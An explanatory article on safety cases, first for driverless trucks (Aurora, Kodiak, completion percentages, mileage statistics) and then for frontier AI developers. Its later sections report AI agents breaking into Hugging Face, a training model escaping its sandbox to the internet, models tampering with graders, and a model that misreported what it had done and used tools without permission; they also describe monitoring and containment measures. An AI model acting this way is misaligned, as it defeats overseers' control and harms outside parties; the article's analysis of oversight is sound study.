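Burnette said that at 99 percent, Kodiak still had to assess risks specific to highways, finish verifying its primary and backup control systems, and complete the remaining simulation tests. That seems like a lot for 1 percent, because a truck with nobody on board depends on the backup control system when the primary one fails, and highway risks are presumably the main reason for having a separate highway safety case. Kodiak may have had only final checks left in each area, or its definition may give these tasks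 little weight. Burnette's description is more useful than the percentage because it names subjects that a reader can ask about at launch.

Kodiak had not yet launched its long-haul service at the time of that call. In September, its trucks still carried a safety observer between Dallas and Houston, though Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reported that they were completing the run without the observer taking control. Kodiak said it would remove the observer by the end of the year, starting with five trucks carrying goods for IKEA on a 219-mile stretch of the corridor. Aurora had needed between two and three months to get from 99 percent to 100, and Kodiak had less time than that to meet its deadline. This comparison is only a reason to watch the date, because a percentage point may represent quite different amounts of work at the two companies.

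PlusAI's progress slowed from four points in the second half of 2025 to 3.3 in the first half of 2026, which left 6.6 points to go. At the latest pace it would reach 100 percent around the middle of 2027, in line with its target. If the remainder took 15 months, as Aurora's last seven points did, it would finish in the autumn of 2027, still within the target year but with little time left to launch. PlusAI says it will reach 100 percent before it launches, so the next two updates should show whether the plan is realistic.

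### A person returns to the driver's seat

Aurora closed its safety case in April 2025 and began regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston on 27 April. By its 8 May shareholder letter, it had two driverless trucks scheduled each day and had covered more than 4,000 miles. Aurora wrote that it had validated and approved the software and the launch trucks, including their duplicate braking, steering and power systems. It had also briefed federal and state officials confidentially.

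A couple of weeks after the launch, the truck maker PACCAR, which owns Kenworth and Peterbilt, asked Aurora to put observers back in the cabs, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Aurora agreed and put a person back in the driver's seat. In May 2025, Aurora said PACCAR had asked for this because its base vehicle contained prototype parts. The observer would not drive, and Aurora said it was confident the truck could operate safely without one.

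Aurora had known about the prototype parts since at least November 2023, when Urmson told investors that the company's new Peterbilt trucks had prototype systems for driverless operation, including duplicate braking, steering and power. On the same call he criticised competitors who had taken the driver out for demonstrations, saying none had used a truck that its manufacturer and main suppliers had developed or approved for commercial driverless operation. He thought Aurora's close work with truck makers was the only approach that would lead to large-scale deployment, but eighteen months later one of those truck makers wanted a person on board.

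PACCAR's request for an observer shows that, only weeks after Aurora had closed the last vehicle claims, Aurora and the truck's manufacturer disagreed about whether a person should be in the truck. The request does not prove that the trucks were unsafe. A manufacturer might want an observer because it doubts a part, has not finished its own tests, or fears being blamed for a crash. Aurora also had an interest in defending its launch. ARM could not have revealed the disagreement beforehand, because it recorded Aurora's judgement of the evidence and not PACCAR's.

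Another obstacle, also separate from the safety case, was a federal rule that requires the driver of a disabled truck to set out warning devices, such as reflective triangles, within ten minutes of stopping. Aurora had asked for permission to use flashing lights on the cab, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration refused in December 2024. Aurora told shareholders that it could comply by other means and that the refusal would not delay the launch. It also asked the federal courts to make the agency reconsider. The trucks later got a five-year exemption that allows the lights, according to the German investor page *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026).

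### What "driverless" meant after May 2025

Aurora continued to call its operations driverless after the observers came back. *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports that Aurora's system had passed 370,000 driverless miles in April 2026, with no collisions that Aurora attributed to the system. The same letter says a new fleet will run "without a partner-requested observer". These dates imply that nearly all of the 370,000 miles were driven with an observer in the cab.

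Aurora can defend this use of the word, since the system was driving and the observer's job was to watch. But even if the observer never touched the controls, the miles are better evidence of how the system drives than of what happens when a truck has a problem and nobody is there. Readers of the trade press could also get a different idea of when Aurora had launched, because Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025) put the launch of freight service without a driver in the cab in the second quarter of 2026.

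Aurora addressed the problem by using another manufacturer's truck. FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* described a planned fleet of International Motors LT Series trucks, equipped with Aurora's second-generation hardware, that would not need the observer. Aurora intended to launch the fleet in the second quarter of 2026 and announced the launch that July. It had closed its safety case again for the new truck and hardware before the launch (Aurora, 2026).

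Aurora reported its progress on this second safety case less openly than on the first, for which it had published ARM figures rising from 84 percent to 99. In a letter to shareholders in May 2026, weeks before the launch, Aurora said it was testing the new hardware on roads, on tracks and in laboratories. It gave no ARM figure, so investors could not tell from the letter how close the second safety case was to completion.

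PACCAR's chief executive, Preston Feight, said on 28 July 2026 that the company still did not plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks. PACCAR and Aurora were continuing to work together on a future truck with Aurora's third-generation hardware.

### Beyond the first route

The safety case that closed in April 2025 did not cover driving at night or in the rain. Aurora planned to add both in the second half of 2025, along with heavy wind. It expected this to require only "incremental validation", because it had designed the case to be expanded. According to FreightWaves, Aurora was still validating driving in rain and heavy wind in late 2025 and expected to finish with its January 2026 software release. In May 2026 it was preparing another release for more severe rain and the full range of highway construction zones.

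Aurora added later routes faster. It validated driverless operation between Dallas and Laredo within six weeks of starting supervised runs there, and by May 2026 it had 12 routes. Six weeks may be enough if most of the evidence from earlier highways also applies to the new one. The argument for reusing that evidence would then be the most important part of the route's safety case. If the safety case started at 95 percent because Aurora had carried over old evidence, the percentage would not show whether that evidence applied to the new route.

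The number of trucks has grown more slowly than Aurora forecast. In May 2025 the company anticipated tens of driverless trucks by the end of that year, but by the autumn Urmson expected ten. Aurora then aimed for more than 200 by the end of 2026. *Aurora Innovation Aktie* reported just over 20 built or in the fleet in early December, with production due to rise to 20 a week. According to finanzen.at's *Aurora: 3 Key Takeaways for Long-Term Investors* (2026), Aurora's management blamed supply delays and quality checks on components at its manufacturing partners. The shortfall therefore doesn't by itself suggest a problem with the safety case.

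Burnette told investors that Kodiak's coming launch means trucks running with no person in the cab, which is stricter than how Aurora used the word "driverless" in 2025. If Kodiak announces a launch while an observer is still on board, readers can hold it to Burnette's definition, whatever its ARM figure is at the time.

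## What a completion percentage can establish

A completion percentage measures how much of the work on a safety case is finished. Readers can easily mistake it for confidence that the safety argument is sound, or for the risk that the truck poses on the road. A developer that is 99 percent finished has 1 percent of the work left, while a reviewer who is 99 percent confident thinks there is one chance in 100 that the argument is wrong. A truck that completes 99 percent of its trips without crashing is far too dangerous to launch, because at two trips a day, roughly Aurora's schedule in its first weeks, it would crash about every seven weeks.

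Confidence and risk are connected, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula for the connection:

overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose that a truck would have one fatal crash per 100 million miles if its safety argument is correct, and 20 if it is wrong. A reviewer who is 95 percent confident that the argument is correct should expect 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20, or 1.95 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, almost twice the rate in the safety case. At 99 percent confidence, the expected rate falls to 1.19.

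This formula does not include the completion percentage. Finishing more of the work can raise a reviewer's confidence, but how much depends on which work was finished and what the engineers found.

### Counting closed claims

The simplest formula for a weighted measure such as Aurora's is:

completion percentage = 100 × (sum of the weights of the closed claims) ÷ (sum of the weights of all claims)

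The weights can be equal or reflect the hours of work each claim needs. Either way, a closed claim about one subject can make up for an open claim about another.

Suppose two developers have each closed 96 of 100 equally weighted claims, so both report 96 percent. The first is waiting for a supplier's certificate and signatures on three training records. The second has not yet shown that its truck can brake after the main brake controller fails. The first might be ready within days, but the second should not launch until it has that proof, however long that takes.

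If the second developer gave each of its four open brake claims ten times the weight of an ordinary claim, its figure would drop to 96 out of 136, or 71 percent. That would be a better warning, but a reader still couldn't tell whether 71 percent meant unproven brakes or a large backlog of paperwork. Weighting claims by hours of work could make the problem worse, because a short series of brake tests may take less time than the paperwork. A reader who wants to know which of the two trucks is closer to being safe needs the list of open claims.

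The formula also penalises developers for discovering problems. Suppose a developer has closed 90 of 100 equally weighted claims. Its engineers then study construction zones more closely and realise that the safety case needs 20 more claims. The figure falls from 90 percent to 75 percent (90 of 120). The truck is as safe as before and the developer understands it better, but the change looks like a setback to an investor.

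A manager who has to report the figure therefore has a reason to fold a new concern into a claim the team has already closed. The developer may also hide the drop unintentionally. If it closes 20 claims before its next report, it will publish 110 out of 120, or 92 percent. Outsiders would see a rise of two points and would not learn that the list of claims had grown by a fifth.

Aurora's published figures never fell. Perhaps its list of claims was nearly complete from the start, or its engineers closed old claims faster than they added new ones. They also may not have looked hard enough for new ones. If a developer published the number of claims alongside each percentage, readers could at least see whether the list was growing.

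### From single claims to the whole argument

Even when a safety case is 100 percent complete, the evidence for each claim may leave a little doubt, and small doubts can add up. Suppose a truck is safe only if 100 claims are all true, and reviewers are 99 percent sure of each one. If the claims are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in another, the probability that all 100 are true is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent.

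If the reviewers are 99.9 percent sure of each claim, the probability rises to 90 percent. With 500 claims, about as many as Aurora had in its 2022 safety case for driving with nobody on board, it falls to 61 percent. The developer would report that the safety case is 100 percent complete in all three situations.

Real claims are rarely independent. Many may rely on the same simulator, for example, so that one flaw in it would undermine them all. Bloomfield and Rushby describe adding up the doubts about each claim, a cautious method that works however the claims are related. With 1 percent doubt about each of 100 claims, the total is 100 percent, so this method guarantees no confidence in the whole. At the other extreme, if the 100 claims are either all true or all false, confidence in the whole is 99 percent, the same as for a single claim. A reader would have to know how the claims depend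 on each other to tell where between these extremes a safety case lies.

The calculation can also be too pessimistic. Bloomfield and Rushby used to multiply the confidence in each claim, but they no longer recommend this for general use, because it produces very low numbers and mostly ignores the structure of the argument. Some claims support each other. Suppose road-like tests catch 90 percent of a certain kind of software fault, and an automated analysis of the code independently catches 90 percent too. Together they catch 99 percent, so the second claim increases confidence in the software, whereas multiplying would reduce it.

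The 37 percent figure shows how much lower confidence in the whole argument can be than confidence in each part when the argument depends on every part being true. It is not an estimate for any real truck.

### NASA's study of confidence calculations

Researchers have tried since the 1990s to calculate confidence in a safety argument, so that reviewers would not have to rely on judgement alone. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve of these methods for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events linked by probabilities. Six used theories that treat belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately, and one used a weighted average.

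The inventors had mostly supported their methods with a single worked example whose answer looked plausible. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each example, then altered it to check whether the answer still made sense. They kept the inventors' own weights and rules where they could, so that nobody could blame a strange result on misuse. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve methods. The other three could not be tested this way because their papers gave no suitable example.

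Yamamoto's weighted average is the closest of the twelve methods to a completion percentage. A reviewer scores each piece of evidence from −2 (strongly unsatisfied) to 2 (strongly satisfied) and averages the scores up to the top claim. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with ten hazards. Nine had the best score, but the only evidence for the tenth was the responsible engineer's opinion that it probably wasn't under control. The claim that the system was safe still scored 1.85.

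They then treated the nine controlled hazards as one large hazard. The system and the evidence stayed the same, but the score for safety dropped to 1.25. A developer that weights its claims equally has the same problem, since it can raise its completion percentage by splitting a closed claim into several. Weighting claims by hours would prevent this, provided the estimate of total work didn't change.

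A more elaborate method gave similar results. Graydon and Holloway used it on an argument with 21 hazards and made the evidence about one of them almost worthless, cutting its score from 0.80 to 0.05. The overall score fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the system would still have passed. When they combined 19 of the other hazards into one, the overall score fell to 0.08.

Another of their tests varied the confidence that the list of hazards was complete. With 99.9 percent confidence in the list, the method gave 90 percent confidence that the system was safe. With 0.1 percent confidence in the list, it still gave 86 percent, which is too high for a system whose engineers have almost certainly missed hazards. The same concern applies to a completion percentage, which can't count a claim that the developer never thought to write.

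One example shows how a reviewer can reward good records of bad work.

One method includes a questionnaire about a developer's list of hazards. Its questions cover whether the person who checked the list was independent of the person who wrote it, whether records show who attended the hazard workshops, and whether there is information on everyone's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers with a long history of incompetence who worked independently and had perfect attendance records. Their list could earn the highest marks, because a history of incompetence counts as information on competence.

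Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these failures come mostly from calculating too early. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers deal with the defeaters and check the logic before they assign probabilities. A claim that a hazard is under control would fail at that stage if the engineer responsible thought otherwise, and the assessment would stop until someone fixed the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby also consider the regrouping of hazards contrived. They argue that if a developer splits one test campaign into ten, each part deserves less confidence than the whole, so the average shouldn't change much.

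This is a good defence of their method, but they concede that a number can't replace the check for a fatal gap. They also acknowledge that practitioners in several surveys and interviews showed little enthusiasm for quantitative methods.

Graydon and Holloway did not study completion percentages, and the truck companies don't present theirs as measures of confidence. Their results are a warning to readers who treat the figures that way. Graydon and Holloway also proposed tests that a truck company could adapt. One is to give the same safety case to different people and see whether their figures are similar. Another is to check, over many systems, whether higher figures go with fewer accidents. Only one company's figure has reached 100 percent, so nobody can do the second test for driverless trucks yet.

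### Confirmation bias

The percentage also depends on how fairly the developer judges its own evidence. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and probably the best-known critic of safety cases, discusses them alongside other ways of certifying dangerous systems in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias first among the problems she sees in safety cases. People asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook evidence against it.

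The bias could spread to the people who review the case. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, the safety researcher Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's concern that a regulator may adopt the mindset of those presenting the evidence when it should act as their adversary. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a related problem, a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety and spend little time making the system safe.

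Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld was unconvinced, and asked in the same discussion, *NYTimes* (2014), why the engineers who assess civil aircraft don't suffer badly from confirmation bias if it is such a big problem. A message titled *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* adds that some companies present the same case for the same equipment to both civil aviation assessors and safety case assessors. Its writer had seen no systematic difference in how the two groups worked.

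These replies make it less likely that safety cases are unusually prone to bias. But they rest on personal experience, and both kinds of assessor could be equally biased. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases because those criticisms rest on false premises, such as the idea that developers only write safety cases at the end of development. But they accept confirmation bias as a credible risk. They seem right about that, and publishing a percentage could add to the risk. The figure rises when engineers find support for a claim and can fall when they find a reason to doubt one, so a company that wants a higher figure has more to gain from looking for support than from looking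 for problems.

Bias of this kind affects how much a reader can learn from a high figure, because a developer can sincerely report 99 percent while overlooking a serious hazard. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a developer's truck is safe. Suppose also that 95 percent of developers with safe trucks would report 99 percent shortly before launch, and so would 90 percent of developers with unsafe ones. After seeing the report, the reader should raise the estimate from 80 percent to just 81:

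(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.81

If only 10 percent of developers with unsafe trucks would report such a figure, the same calculation would give 97 percent. These numbers are invented, but the same comparison matters for any piece of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a version of it, called Good's measure, for judging evidence inside a safety case. It is the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, that of seeing the evidence if the claim is true to that of seeing it if the claim is false. When the two probabilities are nearly equal, the measure is close to zero and the evidence is almost useless for judging the claim.

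A report of 99 percent would be stronger evidence if developers with unsafe trucks had trouble producing one. They would have more trouble if the assessor often refused to close claims. The report would also be stronger evidence if the developer's past figures had gone down when its engineers found new hazards, since readers would know that it reported bad news too.

### Driving records before launch

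Looking at how the trucks drive can't easily replace the paperwork, because fatal crashes are rare and a clean record is weak evidence of safety until it is very long.

Suppose a truck has driven n miles without a fatal crash. If its true rate is r fatal crashes per mile, the probability of such a record is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. The 95 percent upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n, because at any higher rate a record this clean would have had less than a 5 percent chance.

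Aurora passed 250,000 driverless miles on its way to the 370,000 it reported in April 2026. If none of those miles included a fatal crash, the upper bound at 250,000 miles is 3 ÷ 250,000, or 1,200 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The best-known study of this problem uses the official American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The driving record alone is therefore consistent with anything from perfectly safe trucks to trucks about 1,100 times as deadly as ordinary traffic. The 1.09 rate covers all vehicles, and the rate for heavy trucks is different, but even if it were twice as high, the gap would be more than 500-fold. At 370,000 miles, the bound is still about 810 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

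In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous vehicles would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 percent confidence that their fatality rate was no worse than 1.09 per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* describes this result, and the 3/n rule gives the same answer. A fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 200,000 miles a year, would need about seven years to cover that distance. A single fatal crash, whoever caused it, would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

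Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't demonstrate safety before launch by test driving alone. They found that some questions would take hundreds of billions of miles to answer. The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, agrees, if accident-free driving is the only evidence. He adds that the calculation assumes the vehicle and how people use it stay the same. Aurora regularly changes its software and adds routes, so strictly speaking the count of miles would have to restart from zero with each release.

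Developers write safety cases to get around this limit by breaking a rare event into parts they can test. Suppose a truck's main brake controller fails once in ten million miles. Engineers would hardly ever see this on the road, but they can cause the failure on a test track. If they do so 300 times and the backup stops the truck every time, the 3/n rule puts the backup's failure rate below 1 percent. The controller and its backup would then fail together less than once in a billion miles. Showing this by ordinary driving would take three billion miles.

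The 300 tests can stand in for three billion miles only if several assumptions hold. The failures on the track have to resemble real ones, and the supplier's figure of one failure in ten million miles has to be right. No single event, such as the loss of a shared power supply, must be able to disable both the main controller and the backup. A safety case should state each assumption as a claim and give the evidence for it. If the developer closes the claim about the power supply without enough evidence, the calculation could be badly wrong even though the reported completion is 100%.

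### What large mileage can add after launch

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has a record long enough for useful comparisons. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five urban areas by the end of June, according to figures updated on 24 September 2026 (Waymo, 2026). The fleet added about 50 million of those miles in three months, so it covers more in a day than Aurora's trucks covered in their first year.

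| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

In the most serious category, Waymo had about three crashes, 55 fewer than the 58 the benchmark predicts for human drivers. Luck could explain only a little of that difference. A fleet that averages nine such crashes over this distance would record three or fewer only about 2 percent of the time, and nine would still be 84 percent below the benchmark.

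The choice of benchmark affects the result more than chance does. Waymo takes human crash rates from police reports and adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the 32 percent that federal researchers estimate are never reported to the police. Without that second adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82 percent to roughly 74 percent. The human rate varies greatly between cities, from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rates there are 0.56 and 0.67. Most of the difference between Waymo's 71 percent reduction in Phoenix and its 90 percent reduction in San Francisco therefore comes from the difference in human crash rates.

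*Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (Infobae, 2026) cites critics who object that the average human driver is a weak benchmark, because the average includes old cars and distracted people. In their view, the comparison mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. This is a fair objection to the claim that Waymo's software drives better than a careful person in a new car, but it matters less to a pedestrian, who shares the road with the cars and drivers that are actually there.

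The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison over about 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the institute found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure, but that in Austin Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than human drivers'. The institute's president, David Harkey, warned that the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

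Waymo's mileage is almost exactly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, yet Clubic reports that the company still doesn't have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Its results also come from cars on city streets, so they are weak evidence of how safe a loaded truck would be on an interstate, where speeds are higher and stopping takes much longer.

Waymo calls the crash data a retrospective validation and says it judges readiness through its safety case. But the data can be used to test parts of a safety case that nobody could test on the road before launch. Waymo breaks its crashes down by type, and the category closest to the sideswipes that Aurora designed its trucks to avoid is sideways collisions with other vehicles. The benchmark predicts 68 injury crashes of this type for human drivers, and Waymo had 12. The human rate is about one such crash every four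 million miles. If the rate on highways is at all similar, human drivers would probably have had none in Aurora's 370,000 miles either, so Aurora will need many more miles before its record can confirm or contradict its claims about sideswipes.

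## What frontier AI developers publish about their safety cases

No frontier AI developer appears to have published a completion percentage for a safety case, or a full safety case for one of its models. The closest public documents are sketches and templates, some by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Feakins and colleagues call these sketches theoretical. The sketches show what an argument about a model might look like, without making the case for a real launch.

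OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish some of what would go into a safety case. OpenAI has described how it reviews its safety cases. Anthropic publishes a long argument about catastrophic risk and a list of safety goals with dates. Google DeepMind publishes test results for its models and keeps its safety case reviews internal.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 20 September, another OpenAI model that was supposed to have no internet access reached the internet during training by exploiting a configuration error in DNS, the system that turns web names into addresses. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

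About a week after the second incident, OpenAI published guidelines for training frontier models safely. They apply to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express) notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment, either internally or to customers. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star we are building towards" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

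Before a team starts or continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines require it to write a safety argument that covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. The fullest account of the guidelines is 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, written for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

Alignment training aims to make a model act as its developers intend. Models sometimes score well without doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that checks their work, and rewarding this trains them to cheat. OpenAI wants people and AI agents to look for flaws in training tasks that allow this and fix them.

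Containment means keeping the model inside a sandbox, a restricted computing environment. OpenAI plans to have models from its own training runs attack the sandbox so that engineers can find and fix its weaknesses. It also wants to store records of the agents' actions where nobody can edit them, so that investigators can trust them.

OpenAI wants a monitoring system that catches nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour and sends urgent alerts to a person on call. If nobody acknowledges an alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically.

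Once the team has written its argument, another team member writes a dissent. That person looks for holes in the argument, which Assurance 2.0 calls defeaters, and independently estimates the risk. The training team has to respond. The dissent counters confirmation bias because one person's job is to find what the others overlooked. How well this works depends on who chooses the dissenter, how much time that person gets, and whether a weak response from the training team can delay the run.

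Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the argument, and any one of them can veto the run. This is stricter than the rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 policy on deploying models with dangerous capabilities. There, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards and company leadership can reject the recommendation. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

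When each person holds a veto, one sceptic can stop a run. But all the veto holders are senior managers at a company that needs new models. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI commentator thezvi suggests extending the veto to the board and technical staff, so that it is not concentrated at one level of management.

The senior leader in charge of a run is responsible for both the safety argument and the response to any incident, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews. This gives the leader a reason to prevent incidents, but may also encourage them to classify incidents as minor.

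Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can review the safety argument, and auditors are supposed to get enough access to verify it. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security hole in a sandbox, OpenAI should be ready to pause every run that depends on the argument. This requires the kind of traceability described earlier, so that OpenAI can identify which runs relied on that sandbox.

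After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause by removing parts of the training or rerunning the model from an earlier point. OpenAI then publishes the findings and the changes it has made. It also promises to notify affected outsiders as soon as possible.

The public can check very little of this directly.

| Practice in OpenAI's guidelines | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| A team member writes a dissent and the training team responds | Nothing, unless OpenAI releases the dissent |
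| Senior leaders can each veto a run | Which roles have a veto, but not whether anyone has used it |
| Auditors get enough access to verify the argument | Whatever the auditors are free to publish |
| An unanswered alert pauses the run | Nothing, unless OpenAI reports the pause |
| OpenAI publishes its findings after a serious incident | Whether findings appear for incidents already known outside the company |

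Publishing incident findings is the easiest promise to hold OpenAI to, especially when outsiders already know about the incident. Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it, so people would have noticed if OpenAI had published nothing. If a model misbehaves entirely inside OpenAI's own systems, nobody outside the company knows to expect a report.

According to 卜, OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them and expected to revise them in the following weeks. thezvi thinks they would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but doubts that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants a model's attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it, because otherwise a developer could record no incidents while its model keeps trying to escape.

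### OpenAI's November post

On 18 November 2026, seven weeks after calling safety cases a north star, OpenAI wrote that it had "introduced new processes such as safety cases". The statement is in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes how the company manages a model from training to release. OpenAI says the new requirements slow its releases.

The post divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring, because it can't yet be confident that the model is aligned. It now trains frontier models with no live internet access. A model has more access once employees or customers start using it, so OpenAI then relies more on alignment and on controls built into the product. OpenAI monitors every internal deployment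 in which a model uses tools.

IT之家 also reports that OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can halt a model's further output within 35 seconds of a stop command. The specific figure makes this claim more informative than a statement that OpenAI can intervene quickly. A safety case would also have to show that 35 seconds is fast enough, which depends on how much harm an agent can do in that time and how long it takes someone to notice the problem and give the command.

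Readers can't tell from OpenAI's wording which models have a safety case, or whether every safety review examines one. A review might consist of a structured argument with a dissent attached, or a meeting about test results. OpenAI adds that its safety advisory group and the board committee "may" be involved in the decisions, but doesn't say how often. The change from September to November suggests progress, but outsiders have only OpenAI's word that what it now calls a safety case would meet the standard it described in September. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI has agreed to show safety case documentation to at least one outside group, Transluce.

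There is better public evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release. In late September the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more inclined to proceed with a task without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

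Anyone can confirm that OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons for holding it back, since chief executive Sam Altman said the model would not have been good for users. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra also shows only that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse, not whether GPT-6 Astra was safe enough. A safety case needs a standard that does not depend on how the previous model behaved.

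OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, which it says explains how its practices match new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). Like the Preparedness Framework, it is a company-wide policy, so it cannot show that a particular model is safe.

### One of Anthropic's safety goals

Anthropic reorganised its public safety documents in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the new version introduced Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from Anthropic's models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a detailed list of non-binding safety goals.

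The same revision dropped Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause. Anthropic argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a careful company that falls behind can do less for safety. But the roadmap gives the public less to hold Anthropic to than Aurora's promise not to launch until its safety case was closed, because Anthropic can miss a goal on the roadmap and still release a model.

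The roadmap lets readers follow individual goals over time. One was "World-class internal red-teaming". Red-teaming means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic already paid outsiders who found ways around its safeguards, but it expected more sophisticated attackers in future.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company set this goal on 19 February 2026, with a target date of 1 January 2027. Anthropic marked the goal complete on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early, and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October. The archive keeps the goal's original wording, so Anthropic can't quietly make a goal easier and then claim to have met it.

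A reader can therefore confirm the target date, the completion date and the wording. To judge whether the red-teaming is world-class, a reader would also want to know what kinds of attacker the team can now imitate, and how often the team got past the safeguards compared with the outsiders Anthropic pays. The company decides when the work is good enough to be called "completed", as with "closed" in Aurora's safety case.

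Two earlier goals were easier to meet. One was to launch ambitious research projects. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company met this goal in April 2026 by choosing two projects and starting work on them. Anthropic then replaced it with more detailed goals for the two projects. The other was to write an internal report on how different rules for keeping data could improve its safeguards. Both steps are useful, but a company can start a project or write a report without making its models any safer.

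A completion percentage calculated from the roadmap would be misleading, because Anthropic moves finished goals to the archive and adds new ones, so the list is mostly unfinished work however much the company has done. Even if Anthropic met every goal, readers would still need an argument that doing so makes the next model safe enough.

### One claim from Anthropic's Risk Report

The Risk Reports come closer to giving such a reason. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026, the first under the new policy, is over 100 pages long and evaluates how far the company's models pose several kinds of catastrophic risk, given what the models can do and the protections in place. The system card that Anthropic publishes with each new model also analyses some of these risks for that model.

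One of the report's claims is that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research and development is "very low". The claim covers Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model. The worry is that AI systems could speed up research, including AI research, so much that people can't keep it safe.

The claim is clearly limited to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and Anthropic gives an argument for it, so it is more informative than a completion percentage. The stated limit also lets readers see when the claim no longer applies. For example, it does not cover Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released by the end of September 2026.

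A claim that a risk is "very low" is harder to assess than one with a numerical threshold. In the illustrative safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Two reviewers could disagree about whether a model meets that standard, but they would know what they disagreed about. If one reviewer takes "very low" to mean one in a thousand and another one in ten million, both could accept the claim even though their thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000.

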